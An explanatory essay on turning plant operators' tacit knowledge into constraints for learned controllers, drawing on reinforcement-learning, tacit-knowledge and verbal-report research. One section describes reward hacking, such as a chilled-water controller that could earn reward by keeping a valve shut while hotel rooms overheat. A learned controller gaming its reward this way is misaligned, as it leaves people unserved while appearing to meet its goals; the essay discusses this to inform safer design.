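# Turning unwritten operator expertise into constraints for learned control systems

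## Operators, learned controllers and the limits they must keep

Operators supervise and adjust running industrial and infrastructure processes, such as power grids, furnaces, water works and chemical plants. Most work in control rooms, on rotating shifts. In the United States, a new operator in a power-station control room usually needs only a high school diploma to start, but takes several years of on-site training and experience to become fully competent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*. Manuals and written procedures contain part of what operators learn in those years. Some of the rest is about what not to do at a particular plant, and operators either pass it from shift to shift by word of mouth or never pass it on.

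Engineers now train computer programs to do parts of the same work. Such a program reliably stays within a limit only if its designers build that limit in. If only the operators know about a limit, the program will stay within it by chance, if at all.

### What operators decide

Grid dispatchers issue the switching orders that route current around a line under repair. They also respond when a transformer or line fails, because one failure can cascade into wider outages. Power station operators start and stop generators and divide the load among them.

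Little of this work involves moving valves by hand. When large continuous plants appeared around 1920, companies put one operator at each valve, but they soon found this impractical, and automatic controllers took over the fast work. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) describes a modern process plant as a stack of layers sorted by speed. The lowest layer works in seconds, the next in minutes, and the layers above those in hours, days and weeks. Each layer passes setpoints (target values for a temperature, flow or level) to the one below. In the bottom layer, a feedback loop compares the measured value with its setpoint and adjusts a valve to close the gap, much as cruise control holds a car's speed. Skogestad notes that people often still make the decisions above that layer.

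Human-factors researchers call this role supervisory control, whereas Skogestad uses "supervisory" for a layer of the control system, whoever or whatever runs it. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines the role as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically, and divides it into five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. An operator at a water works might plan to have full tanks by morning, start a pump, watch the level, step in when a main bursts, and remember next time how fast the tanks emptied. Much unwritten knowledge must come from the last step.

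The fast and slow parts also divide emergencies between them. In a nuclear plant, extreme abnormalities trigger the main safeguards electronically, while people take the follow-up actions and handle less threatening failures on their own. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy also recorded a common belief that people far outperform any computer-based optimal controller in non-routine circumstances. They attributed this partly to engineers being unable to put numbers on the criteria for good control, a problem that faster computers do not solve.

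Mussi, Metelli and colleagues found in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that engineers in power-grid control rooms still explore remedies by hand and check them in simulation. The engineers can change how lines connect, ask generators to raise or lower output, limit consumption or draw on batteries, and they rely on experience to choose among these options. Each decision has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. After an overload alarm, the operator has to act before the heated line expands enough to trigger an automatic disconnection.

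### Controllers that learn

A learned controller is a control program trained on data or in simulation. The main method here is reinforcement learning, in which the program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski, 2022) sets out the method's four basic terms for a real water works, where four pumps of different sizes lift treated water into two tanks on higher ground. The tanks are 10 metres deep and together hold 16,000 cubic metres.

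- The *state* is what the controller has to go on at a given minute: the tank level, current consumption, the time of day, the month, the last pump choice, how long the pumps have run that day, and whether the level has yet dropped below 6 metres.
- The *action* is to run one of the four pumps, or none.
- The *reward* is a number that follows each action. Here it combines energy efficiency, safe tank levels, few pump switches and fresh water.
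- The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and it is what training produces.

The aim of training is to find the policy π that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Each training episode lasts one day, divided into 1,440 one-minute steps.

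A learned controller can work at either level of the plant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments on cooling two commercial buildings, in which the program recommended setpoints to the existing controllers and returned control to the building's normal operating sequence when it had no safe action. In other designs, the program replaces the feedback loop and drives the valves itself. The reward must then convey everything the old error signal did, as *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out, and the controller will not pursue any goal the designers leave out of the reward.

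A learned controller can score well while breaking a limit that its designers forgot to write down. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to set a hotel's chilled-water valves, with a reward that balances comfort against energy use. They left out an obvious refinement, extra reward for using less energy than a target, because a controller could earn it by keeping the valve shut while the rooms heat up. Such a controller would be working correctly under a reward that omitted a requirement hotel engineers take for granted, that guests must stay cool. Ali and colleagues describe this as a flaw in a possible reward. No hotel overheated, and their controller has so far run only in shadow mode, where the system logs its advice but never carries it out.

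Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping types. In the first, the reward is flawed, as with the shut valve. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment allows a shortcut that the designers assumed nobody would take. The usual remedy for the second type is to fix bugs or enforce constraints "that were previously left implicit". Operators' unwritten limits are a likely source of this type.

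### Constraints, rewards, procedures and rules of thumb

A constraint is a condition on states or actions that the controller must satisfy, however much reward it gives up. At the water works, the level in the tanks should never fall below 3 metres, so that operators have a reserve for unexpected events. If this is a constraint, the controller must not let the level fall to 2.9 metres, however much electricity that would save. If the requirement is instead part of the reward, the controller can trade it off against other goals. Donâncio and colleagues took this second approach. Between 2 and 3 metres, their reward falls by 10 points for each metre of shortfall, so a controller could in principle earn more reward overall by letting the level drop below 3 metres to save electricity.

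How much the choice between a penalty and a constraint matters depends on the size of the penalty. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in simulated buildings that had to keep every zone within its comfort band. The first tests used an optimiser that plans from a model of the building. Penalty and constraint gave the same behaviour once the penalty for discomfort exceeded the "shadow price", meaning the marginal cost of meeting the requirement. With a smaller penalty, the optimiser accepted more discomfort to save energy. In one such case, comfort losses rose about sixfold while energy cost and carbon fell by 3%. The shadow price also varied from building to building. On 48 new buildings, the penalty that had worked best on the training buildings therefore scored 3.9% worse than a hard constraint.

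Their results for reinforcement learning are less clear-cut. A controller trained with a fixed penalty never learned to meet the requirement. A controller with a layer that corrected each action before it took effect met the requirement from the start, but it got worse with longer training, and one trained with a self-adjusting penalty overtook it. The correcting layer also needs a model that predicts what each action will do. Chen and colleagues found that a penalty is the better treatment when a requirement costs more to meet than it is worth. A fair test of an operator's statement is therefore to ask whether they would give up the requirement for any saving.

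Engineers can enforce a limit with a low-level program and also add a penalty to the learner's reward. The program may enforce the limit well enough on its own but give the learner too little feedback about it during training, which the penalty provides.

Procedures and rules of thumb are also easy to confuse with constraints. A procedure is a sequence of steps, such as those for bringing a pump back after maintenance, whereas a constraint rules some things out and leaves the rest open. A rule of thumb, or heuristic, is advice that usually works and that a competent operator will drop when circumstances call for it. The water works' records, which cover three years at one-minute intervals, show operators filling the tanks before the peak in demand, letting the level fall through the day so that the water gets exchanged, and generally using each pump no more than once a day. Those look like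 rules of thumb. A controller that could never start a pump twice in a day, for example, would be unable to respond properly to a burst main. But an operator may well say "we never do that" in the same tone about restarting a pump and about emptying a tank, so somebody has to work out which is the constraint.

Encoding an operator's habit as a numerical reward can also lose part of the habit's purpose. Donâncio and colleagues encoded the daily exchange of water as a bonus of 10 points the first time the level drops below 6 metres. A controller could earn the bonus by letting the level dip briefly from 6.1 to 5.9 metres, which would renew hardly any water. The researchers say they do not assume their rewards lead to optimal policies.

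### Limits on paper and limits in people's heads

Many limits are already written down. Equipment has ratings, such as the current a power line can carry without exceeding its rated temperature. Laws cap emissions and contaminants. Protective devices have trip settings, the values at which they automatically disconnect equipment. Grid operators also follow the N−1 criterion, which means they plan for the loss of any single element. An engineer can take all of these limits from documents and give them to a controller.

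Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, set out to control a power grid without expert knowledge. In a simulated grid of five substations, their controller consistently cut power losses while keeping the grid stable. But their simulator, which the French grid operator RTE developed, already contains a good deal of what experts know. It ends the run at a blackout or when a customer goes unserved, and it classes some actions as illegal, such as reconnecting a line under maintenance. The controller can then give forbidden actions a probability of zero, but none of this enforces a limit that nobody put into the simulator.

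Operators also keep unwritten limits. Suppose the night shift found years ago that a pipe shakes whenever one pump runs with a certain valve half closed, and everyone now avoids the combination. No rating or alarm covers it, and the only sign of it in the plant's records is that the combination never occurs.

### Knowledge that people cannot, or do not, tell

Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person uses in skilled work but has not put into words, and may be unable to. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, whose starting point was that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work on the subject, observes that the slogan could mean either that we cannot tell everything at once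 or that we could never tell some of it.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge goes untold "for no deep reason", because people keep secrets or don't realise the other person needs to know. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and individuals have it by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baking, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

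Collins holds that the first two kinds can in principle be made explicit, and that the third cannot "as far as we can foresee". But knowledge that can be made explicit may not be recoverable by interview. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, in which the radius of the turn should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. A robot might ride by this formula, but no human does, and nobody would learn it by questioning cyclists. An interview could in principle recover the relational kind, a bit at a time, if the interviewer asks the right questions. For an operator who can hear that a pump is about to fail, a microphone and a record of failures would probably work better. With collective knowledge, such as how much discoloured water a town will tolerate, an interviewer can record the current judgement but not the ability to revise it when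 the town changes.

A harder case is a constraint that people follow without knowing it. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. Everyone who succeeded had talked to someone with a working one, rather than relying on written sources alone. Some of them copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without knowing that its length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this can hardly count as tacit knowledge, since apparently no one knew it. I think the objection is right philosophically, and it makes the practical problem worse, because no one could have told an engineer about the constraint.

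Plant operators may follow a habit that protects nothing as firmly as one that protects equipment. A habit may also protect equipment without anyone ever having known why, and in that case interviews cannot recover the reason.

Operators also cannot easily sort their own knowledge into these kinds. Collins remarks that all three feel the same to the person who has them and mostly occur together. An operator who says "you just know" may be relying on a trained ear, a shared standard, or a fact nobody has asked about.

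How much of what operators know can engineers turn into constraints? They might learn this knowledge by asking operators, watching them work, or inferring limits from records of what they did, and each method could miss different things. The builders of expert systems, programs that reason with rules taken mainly from human experts, faced much of this problem decades ago. The remaining question is how anyone would know what is missing, since an incomplete list of constraints looks the same as a complete one.

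## Experiments on people who can control a system but not explain it

Laboratory experiments have tested whether people who learn to control a system can explain how they do it. Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, traces this work to Donald Broadbent, who in 1977 described volunteers running a simulated city transport system. They changed the time between buses and the price of parking, which affected the number of passengers per bus and the parking space available. They controlled the system satisfactorily but could not answer questions about it.

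Broadbent deliberately used a simple system with only two equations. Some German researchers preferred realism, and in one of their studies volunteers governed a simulated town with more than 2,000 linked variables. But nobody can work out exactly what there is to know about a system like that. An experimenter who knows the equations can check everything a person says about the system, while an engineer who interviews an operator about a real plant usually can't.

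### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, used what became the standard system, a small simulated sugar factory. A volunteer acts as manager and decides in each round how many workers to employ, aiming for an output of 9,000 tons. The workforce W (in hundreds) and the output P (in thousands of tons) both run from 1 to 12. In round t, the program calculates

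P(t) = 2W(t) − P(t−1)

Results below 1 become 1, and results above 12 become 12. On about two thirds of rounds the program also moves the output up or down by one unit at random, so the experimenters count 8, 9 and 10 as on target. The experimenters do not tell the manager the equation.

If the last output was 5 and the manager hires 8, the new output is 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, which is too high. If the last output had been 6, hiring 8 would have given 10 and hiring 7 would have given 8, both on target. The best choice is always halfway between the last output and the target. After an output of 6, that would be 7.5, which the program does not allow. Hiring 7 or 8 instead puts the output at the edge of the accepted band, where the random shift pushes it off target about one time in three.

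Keeping the workforce at 900, an obvious strategy for producing 9,000 tons, makes output alternate between 12,000 and 6,000 tons if it starts at 6,000. Only the random shifts ever bring the factory to its target.

### Better control without better answers

Afterwards the volunteers filled in a questionnaire. In a typical question, the workforce was 600 and the output 6,000 tons, and volunteers had to predict the output if the manager then changed the workforce to 900. (The equation gives 12,000 tons.) Over three experiments, Berry and Broadbent found that practice improved control without affecting the answers, whereas verbal instruction improved only the answers. Instruction did improve control when volunteers also talked aloud as they worked, but talking aloud without instruction had no effect.

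Open-ended questions produced even less. Dienes and Berry (1997) report in *Implicit learning* that when experimenters asked volunteers to write down how they had reached the target, many protested that they were "unable to put it into words". Others wrote that they had increased and decreased the workforce to change the sugar level, an answer that an engineer could not turn into a constraint.

People who controlled the system better also tended to answer questions about it worse. Berry and Broadbent calculated ten correlations between control and answers under different conditions, which ranged from 0.21 to −0.80 and averaged −0.31. Broadbent and his colleagues came to think that people learn such tasks either deliberately, in which case they can report what they learned, or by passively picking up which events go together, which they cannot easily report. Some of this work suggested that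 the two ways of learning inhibit each other. If the same were true of plant operators, interviewing the best ones would be a poor way to find out what they know.

The result on instruction also suggests that someone who explains a plant fluently may have learned the explanation in a training course and may make little use of it at the controls.

### What good controllers do not see

Eleven years later, Berry co-wrote a reply to her own finding. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) note that 12 outputs and 12 workforces make 144 combinations, each of which leads to a particular next output, a step they call a state transition. A manager who finds the target early keeps repeating the same few transitions, while one who keeps missing it sees more of the 144. The questionnaire draws on all of them, so the poor manager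 is more likely to have seen the answers. This account explains why good controllers answer badly without assuming two opposed kinds of learning.

They tested this on students at the University of Bonn. In the first experiment, 38 students played two blocks of 30 rounds and then answered 12 questions. These students encountered only about 20 different transitions in each block. In the second experiment, 81 students played three blocks of 20 rounds and answered 24 questions. About half had the same target throughout, and the rest had a new target in each block.

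| Correlation between | First experiment, second block | Second experiment, same target | Second experiment, changing target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different transitions met and rounds on target | −0.40 | −0.47 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Different transitions met and correct answers | 0.37 | 0.33 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Rounds on target and correct answers | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.21 (not significant) | 0.00 |

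The top two rows support the explanation where the target stayed the same. But the bottom row shows the effect that Buchner and colleagues set out to explain, and it was too weak to be significant in any group. They suspected that the first sample mixed different kinds of learner, and used a statistical method to split it in two. Among 28 of the students, control and answers correlated at −0.73. The other ten had learned either almost nothing or nearly everything, and for them the correlation was 0.61. Some of that contrast comes from the method, which sorted the students by these same two scores. But the method did not use the number of transitions, which also correlated as predicted among the 28, at −0.67 with control and 0.64 with answers.

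The results for students with changing targets contradicted the prediction. These students encountered more transitions than the others (39.5 on average, against 31.1) but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7). Buchner and colleagues think these students encountered too many transitions to memorise them effectively. Varied experience seems to help people answer questions only if they encounter each situation often enough.

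### What this could mean for limits

None of these experiments was about constraints, so what follows is an inference. If the sampling explanation is right, operators who keep a plant within its limits may know least about what happens beyond them. An operator who has never let a water tank fall below 3 metres has not seen what happens at 2. They may know the rule but not how much margin it includes, how quickly things go wrong below 3 metres, or whether the rule still holds now that the pumps have been replaced. A colleague who has had several near misses could be a better person to ask. Learning limits from records of operators' actions would have the same problem, because careful operators leave few records of a plant running outside its limits.

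However, the students with changing targets did relatively well on three of the 24 questions in the second experiment, even from starting outputs they had never met. These questions used the smallest or largest possible workforce and were easy to answer, since 100 workers always take the output to the bottom of the scale and 1,200 always take it to the top. People can evidently learn a simple rule about extremes by trying them a few times. This is safe in the sugar factory, where no output is forbidden and a miss does no damage. Operators rarely have that freedom, but they can learn about a limit without crossing it, from a colleague or an accident report.

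### Asking about situations that people have met

The original questions required people to predict output, whereas the manager's job is to choose how many workers to employ. Someone may know that 800 workers is a good choice after an output of 6,000 tons without having considered what 300 would do. Marescaux, Luc and Karnas, in a 1989 experiment that Dienes and Berry describe, therefore asked about choices. For example, they asked volunteers what to do next to reach the target if they had just employed 400 workers and production was then 8,000 tons (either 800 or 900 workers will do). Volunteers answered much better when the situation came from their own session and the target was the one they had practised with. When a situation was one they had previously handled correctly, they gave the same response 57% of the time.

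Dienes and Fahey, in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, found a similar divide. After 80 rounds, their 20 volunteers chose correctly for 26% of the output levels they had met in training and 7% of those they had not. Dienes and Fahey argue that people learn the task as a look-up table of situations and the responses that worked in them. The volunteers' success with a situation did not depend on whether they recognised it as one they had seen. An operator could therefore use past situations to respond correctly without remembering them.

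This is a reason for interviewers to replay a real event from the plant's records and ask what the operator would do at each point. But a learned controller may take the plant into states that no operator has visited, and a look-up table has no entry for those states. An operator who answers confidently about such a state may be guessing.

A European research project led by Oxford came to a compatible view in 1992. According to CORDIS, the European Union's record of the research it funds, the project found that people can control a system successfully while knowing only which actions are appropriate. It also found that this knowledge transfers to new problems less well than knowledge of how the system is put together. People are more likely to gain that structural knowledge if they learn the principles and see more information than the job needs. The experiments used abstract systems and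 simulations of asphalt mixing and intensive care. The project suggested that the findings might apply to chemical plants and power stations, but did not test them there.

Delays also affect how well people can explain a system they control. In a 1988 experiment, Berry and Broadbent had volunteers manage the mood of a simulated person, whose replies depended either on the volunteer's latest choice or on the one before it. Dienes and Berry report that volunteers could answer questions about the immediate relationship but had trouble with the delayed one. Telling volunteers to search for the rule helped in the immediate version but made control worse in the delayed one. Furnaces and water networks have many delays. The limits operators find hardest to put into words may include those where the consequences of a violation appear hours later.

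### Instructions for a novice

A more practical test of what people can explain is whether someone else can use their explanation. Stanley, Mathews and colleagues ran such a test in 1989, using the sugar factory and simulated person tasks. After every ten rounds, they asked learners for complete instructions on how to do the task, and then gave the transcripts to novices. According to Dienes and Berry, novices were helped only by instructions that learners produced about 40 rounds after their own control had improved. Until then, the learners could do something that they could not teach. Dienes and Fahey note that there is no such delay in some other kinds of task, where people's instructions account for their performance immediately and completely.

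McGeorge and Burton, also in 1989, ran an experiment that was closer to the work of a knowledge engineer, who elicits an expert's knowledge and encodes it for a computer. Where they could, they translated the rules of thumb that volunteers reported into computer procedures and ran them on the task. Only about a third of the volunteers had reported rules that performed at least as well as they had themselves.

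Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge is out of reach. Marescaux (1997) reviewed the sugar factory studies in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* and argued that people do have conscious access to what they learn there, and that there was little support for the strong split earlier researchers had proposed. Dienes and Berry agree that people can produce the knowledge when the questions closely match the task, but add that people may not realise they have it, because many volunteers said they were relying on intuition or mostly guessing. In practice, both positions imply that an interviewer learns very little about what an operator knows when the operator cannot answer "how do you do it?"

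### Later experiments

Sævland and Norman (2016), in *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions*, ran the sugar factory task online and asked volunteers before each result how confident they were of hitting the target. Control improved with practice, and spreading the rounds over five days instead of one sitting made no difference to it. Across the group, confidence had no significant relation to accuracy. If the same were true of operators, an engineer could not use their confidence to tell firm limits from doubtful ones.

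*Implicit and explicit learning of socio-emotional information in a dynamic interaction* (Costea, Jurchiș and colleagues, 2022) gives more reason for optimism. In the study, 115 psychology students tried to bring a simulated man's face to a neutral expression. His expression followed an equation modelled on Berry and Broadbent's. The students' success rate rose over 300 rounds from about 14%, roughly what random choice would give, to 31%. In a test afterwards, they reported whether each response came from a guess, an intuition, a rule or a memory. They attributed about half to guesses or intuition, and these succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 56% for responses they attributed to a rule or a memory. The students did use some knowledge without being aware of it, but most of their successes came from knowledge they believed they could state, although the study did not ask them to state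 it.

The same test included a task that resembles a constraint, in which the students had to choose any response that would *not* produce the neutral face. They produced that face by mistake 7% of the time when they relied on a rule or a memory, and 13% of the time, hardly better than chance, when they relied on guesses or intuition. In this experiment, at least, unspoken knowledge did little to help the students avoid an outcome.

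### From students to operators

Most of the volunteers in these studies were students who practised only briefly. Sævland and Norman's volunteers spent 20 to 24 minutes in total on the sugar factory, and Costea and colleagues' whole experiment took about 25 minutes.

The participants had not become very skilled, either. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 managers who hired 900 workers in every round, and the simulated managers averaged 10.3 rounds on target out of 30. Their Bonn students averaged 7.6 in the first block and 9.1 in the second. Dienes and Fahey's volunteers reached 13 out of 40 in their second block, about the same rate as the fixed rule. Berry and Broadbent's volunteers did somewhat better than the Bonn students. Still, in several of these experiments, people may have failed to explain their skill partly because they had so little of it. Five of the Bonn students did state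 a rule, that it was important to keep the workforce at about 900, which the questions about transitions would not have detected.

Operators with decades of experience should be able to explain more than these students could. Buchner and colleagues expected people with long practice to arrive at something like the equation, and so to both control the system and answer questions about it well. The time lag that Stanley and colleagues found also suggests that experienced operators could explain more. Operators also train newcomers and hand over to the next shift, so they have practice at explaining that the students in these experiments lacked. The average correlation of −0.31 therefore doesn't show how much an experienced operator can explain.

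But years of service are a poor measure of how much practice an operator has had near a particular limit. Operators spend most of their time running the plant under normal conditions, and good operators spend even less time near its limits. Someone with thirty years at a plant may have had only a few minutes with the pressure close to its maximum, spread over two or three incidents. Near such limits, the students may be a fairer comparison than they first appear.

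## Records of operators thinking aloud

In the sugar factory experiments, volunteers mostly answered questions after they had finished a block of rounds. Researchers can rely less on people's memory by asking them to talk while they work. In protocol analysis, researchers record people thinking aloud during a task, transcribe the recording and code the transcript (the protocol). In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists tried this method on operators of several slow industrial processes, and one of the studies concerned a limit that operators had to stay within.

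### Five furnaces and one allowance

*Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974) examines the job of sharing electricity among five steel-melting furnaces. The electricity board allowed the steelworks a fixed amount of power in each half-hour, which Bainbridge gives as 50 MW, with severe financial penalties for using more. But the works made the most steel when it used the whole allowance. One operator divided up the power while another ran the furnaces. Each furnace took about five hours to go through its stages, and the five were usually at different stages. Some stages needed a lot of power, some needed a sixth to a third as much, and some needed none. The operator dividing up the power could give a furnace 0, 50, 75 or 100% of what its current stage required, but a cut at certain stages affected the quality of the steel.

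Because the allowance covered the whole half-hour, the furnaces could exceed the average rate for a while without breaking the limit. Suppose they use 20% more than the average for the first 15 minutes. One furnace then enters a stage that needs no power, and the total drops to 20% below the average for the last 15 minutes. The half-hour ends exactly on the allowance. An operator who looked only at the current rate would have cut the power during the first 15 minutes and disturbed the steelmaking unnecessarily.

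Experienced operators and university students did this job on a computer simulation of the melting shop. The two groups differed little on measures of control. They also made only 9 or 10 control actions an hour, so the action log contained little information about how they made decisions. The researchers therefore asked them to think aloud.

### From a tape to a flow diagram

In protocol analysis, the researcher asks a person to say whatever they are thinking, without explaining it. If the person falls silent, the researcher can ask what they are thinking, but should not suggest an answer. The researcher records the speech on tape. In the steelworks study, the computer also logged the displays and control settings once a minute.

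The analyst then divides the transcript into phrases, each about one thing, and gives each phrase a code. Bainbridge used eleven codes. Four covered total power: the present rate, the amount used so far, the predicted usage, and comments on whether the usage called for action. Two covered choosing an action and carrying it out. Another four covered a single furnace: its current stage, its next stage, and some detail of each. The last was for general comments.

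| What an operator might say | Code |
|---|---|
| "We're a bit high." | Comment on power usage |
| "C's in oxidation," | Furnace and its current stage |
| "it'll come off that in a few minutes," | Prediction of the furnace's stage |
| "and then it takes nothing," | Prediction of a detail of that stage |
| "so leave it." | Choice of action |

Next, the analyst groups neighbouring phrases about the same thing into blocks and draws a flow diagram for each block. When several blocks have similar diagrams, the analyst treats them as one routine that the operator applies to different furnaces at different times. Even a single routine is partly the analyst's inference. Bainbridge used capital letters for items the operator had mentioned and lower-case letters for steps the operator must have taken to make the next remark. In the invented example, the operator must have compared the coming drop in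 power with the present excess, but never says so.

Working out the order of the routines requires much more inference. Operators hardly ever stated their strategy, so Bainbridge listed every switch from one kind of activity to another and searched by trial and error for the smallest set of variables that would explain them all. Another analyst might choose a different set that fits equally well.

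For this reason, the last step is to compare the reconstruction with what people did. Sometimes the power usage changed significantly while an operator was talking about the furnaces. The operator mentioned the change only after finishing that topic, in words that suggested they had just noticed it. Bainbridge concluded that operators checked the power at intervals rather than continuously. A transcript alone would not have supported this conclusion, because someone can watch a display without mentioning it.

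### What the furnace operators were doing

About a dozen routines accounted for most of the phrases. Bainbridge's main diagram comes from one person, a melting-shop manager, whose activity depended on whether power usage was within acceptable limits.

When it was, the manager reviewed the furnaces, noting the stage of each and what would come next. If a coming change of stage would push the total too high, the manager chose an action in advance. After the review, the manager chatted with the experimenter and, oddly, seemed to monitor the power continuously only then.

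When usage was outside the limits, the manager first checked whether a furnace was about to change stage in a way that would cancel the error. If so, the right response was to wait. If not, the manager chose a furnace to adjust by rules of priority. Beginners reacted to each error by changing the power, and only slowly learned to take future events into account. They also went through the furnaces in alphabetical order, whereas experienced operators grouped those at the same stage.

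An engineer could easily get the steelworks' constraint wrong without these transcripts. The log would show an experienced operator doing nothing while the furnaces used too much power, which looks like carelessness. The spoken predictions explain the delay and confirm that the limit applied to total use over the half-hour. The priority rules specify where to make cuts when they are unavoidable, which the electricity contract would not.

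The transcripts also showed why operators made some mistakes. An operator might decide to cut the power when a certain furnace changed stage, then do so even though another furnace had meanwhile made the cut unnecessary. Bainbridge notes that transcripts can be the only way to explain such actions. A program trained on the log alone could learn the mistake as good practice.

But the operators said much less about numbers. They announced that the power was too high, or that they would make a change of a certain size, and rarely gave a reason. Bainbridge reports that Cooke and Beishon had earlier found the same with other slow processes. Some of the more sophisticated operators did calculate the effect of an action in kilowatt-hours. For the others, an engineer would know that there was a range of acceptable usage but would have to estimate its limits from the log.

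### What passes through short-term memory

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offered a theory of why people can report only some of their thinking. Short-term memory holds only the few items, perhaps four, that a person is attending to at one time. People who think aloud can report these items. They may also be able to report earlier ones, if they stored them in long-term memory and can retrieve them.

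A beginner may be able to describe a step that an expert no longer notices. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head has to hold intermediate results such as 315 and can say them, while someone who adds 3 and 4 gets 7 with no steps to report. With enough practice, more tasks become like adding 3 and 4. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run perhaps ten times faster but hides its intermediate results.

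Their theory allows for three kinds of gap in a protocol. The person may never have attended to the information, may have attended to it without saying it, or may have forgotten it by the time of the report. People also tend to stop talking when a task is demanding. This makes it harder to find constraints, because operators are probably busiest when the plant is close to a limit.

Ericsson and Simon also distinguish three levels of verbalisation, according to how much work the person has to do before speaking:

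- At Level 1, the thought is already in words, and the person says it aloud. An example is a number that they are keeping in mind.
- At Level 2, the person has to translate the thought into words, as when an operator describes a mental picture of a rising trend. This may slow the task slightly but should not change how the person does it.
- At Level 3, the person has to select or explain. Drivers asked to report every traffic hazard have to check each thought to see if it qualifies. People asked for their reasons may have to work out something they were not thinking about.

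The theory predicts that only Level 3 will change the thinking. In a study by Baranowski that Ericsson and Simon describe, an experimenter asked clinical psychologists to think aloud and questioned them whenever a judgement seemed to need more explanation. They took two or three times as long as colleagues who worked in silence, and the pattern of their earlier judgements predicted their new ones less well. The obvious way to collect constraints is to tell operators, "Say so whenever you avoid something dangerous", but this is a Level 3 instruction. It would probably produce more constraints than ordinary thinking aloud, but the operator might have only just worked some of them out.

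### Reasons that people give afterwards

Psychologists had good reason to worry about explanations. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgements, and instead report whatever seems a plausible cause. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

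Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. After they had been stuck for a while, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a different hint, which Maier knew to be useless, and all of them credited that one.

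If operators give the wrong reason for a sound habit, an engineer may record the right constraint with the wrong reason. For example, operators might never restart a certain pump within an hour and say that its motor would overheat, when the real danger is a pressure surge in the pipe. An engineer who later fits a better-cooled motor may then remove the constraint, even though a restart could still cause a surge.

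This evidence counts more against questions asked afterwards than against thinking aloud. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies do not show people could never be accurate. They asked people for causes seconds or minutes after the event. Ericsson and Simon reply that people never attended to the information needed to answer such questions, and so have to infer it. They also point out that in Maier's results, everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint, while those who forgot it said the solution had come to them all at once.

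In *Verbal Reports in Psychological Investigations*, Praetorius and Duncan (1986) went further and called general scepticism about verbal reports self-defeating. A researcher who asks people to solve a problem already assumes that they can talk sensibly about problems and solutions, and has no independent record of their thoughts that could show their reports to be wrong. Praetorius and Duncan thought it more useful to ask how reliable the reports could become with better methods.

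Praetorius helped run an experiment in which operators diagnosed faults on a simple simulation of a nuclear power plant. The operators did rather well on the simulator but much worse on a questionnaire about how to diagnose faults. It emerged in an informal interview afterwards that they had experienced the questionnaire as a different task. This fits the sugar factory results, where people answered far better when the questions resembled the decisions they had been making.

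### Start-ups of power stations

Operators in working plants seem to leave out practised steps when they think aloud. In *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, Rasmussen (1976) analysed protocols recorded while operators started up thermal power stations. The operators mostly reported the plant's state and what they were doing. They mentioned very little planning, and seemed to know what was going on and where to look. They described their reasoning in more detail only when something unfamiliar came up.

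Rasmussen thinks it more likely that operators were using routines they could not put into words, guided by a "process feel" for how the plant behaves, than that they just found it hard to keep talking for long periods. They also picked up convenient signals such as the clicks of relays. An operator who relies on a click may never mention it, and a learned controller that receives only instrument readings will lack that signal.

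The operators seldom quoted readings as numbers. When they did, it was typically because they had to compare the reading with a prescribed reference value. A number spoken aloud is therefore a good sign that a limit or target applies. But these values were already prescribed, so an engineer could presumably have found many of them in the plant's documents.

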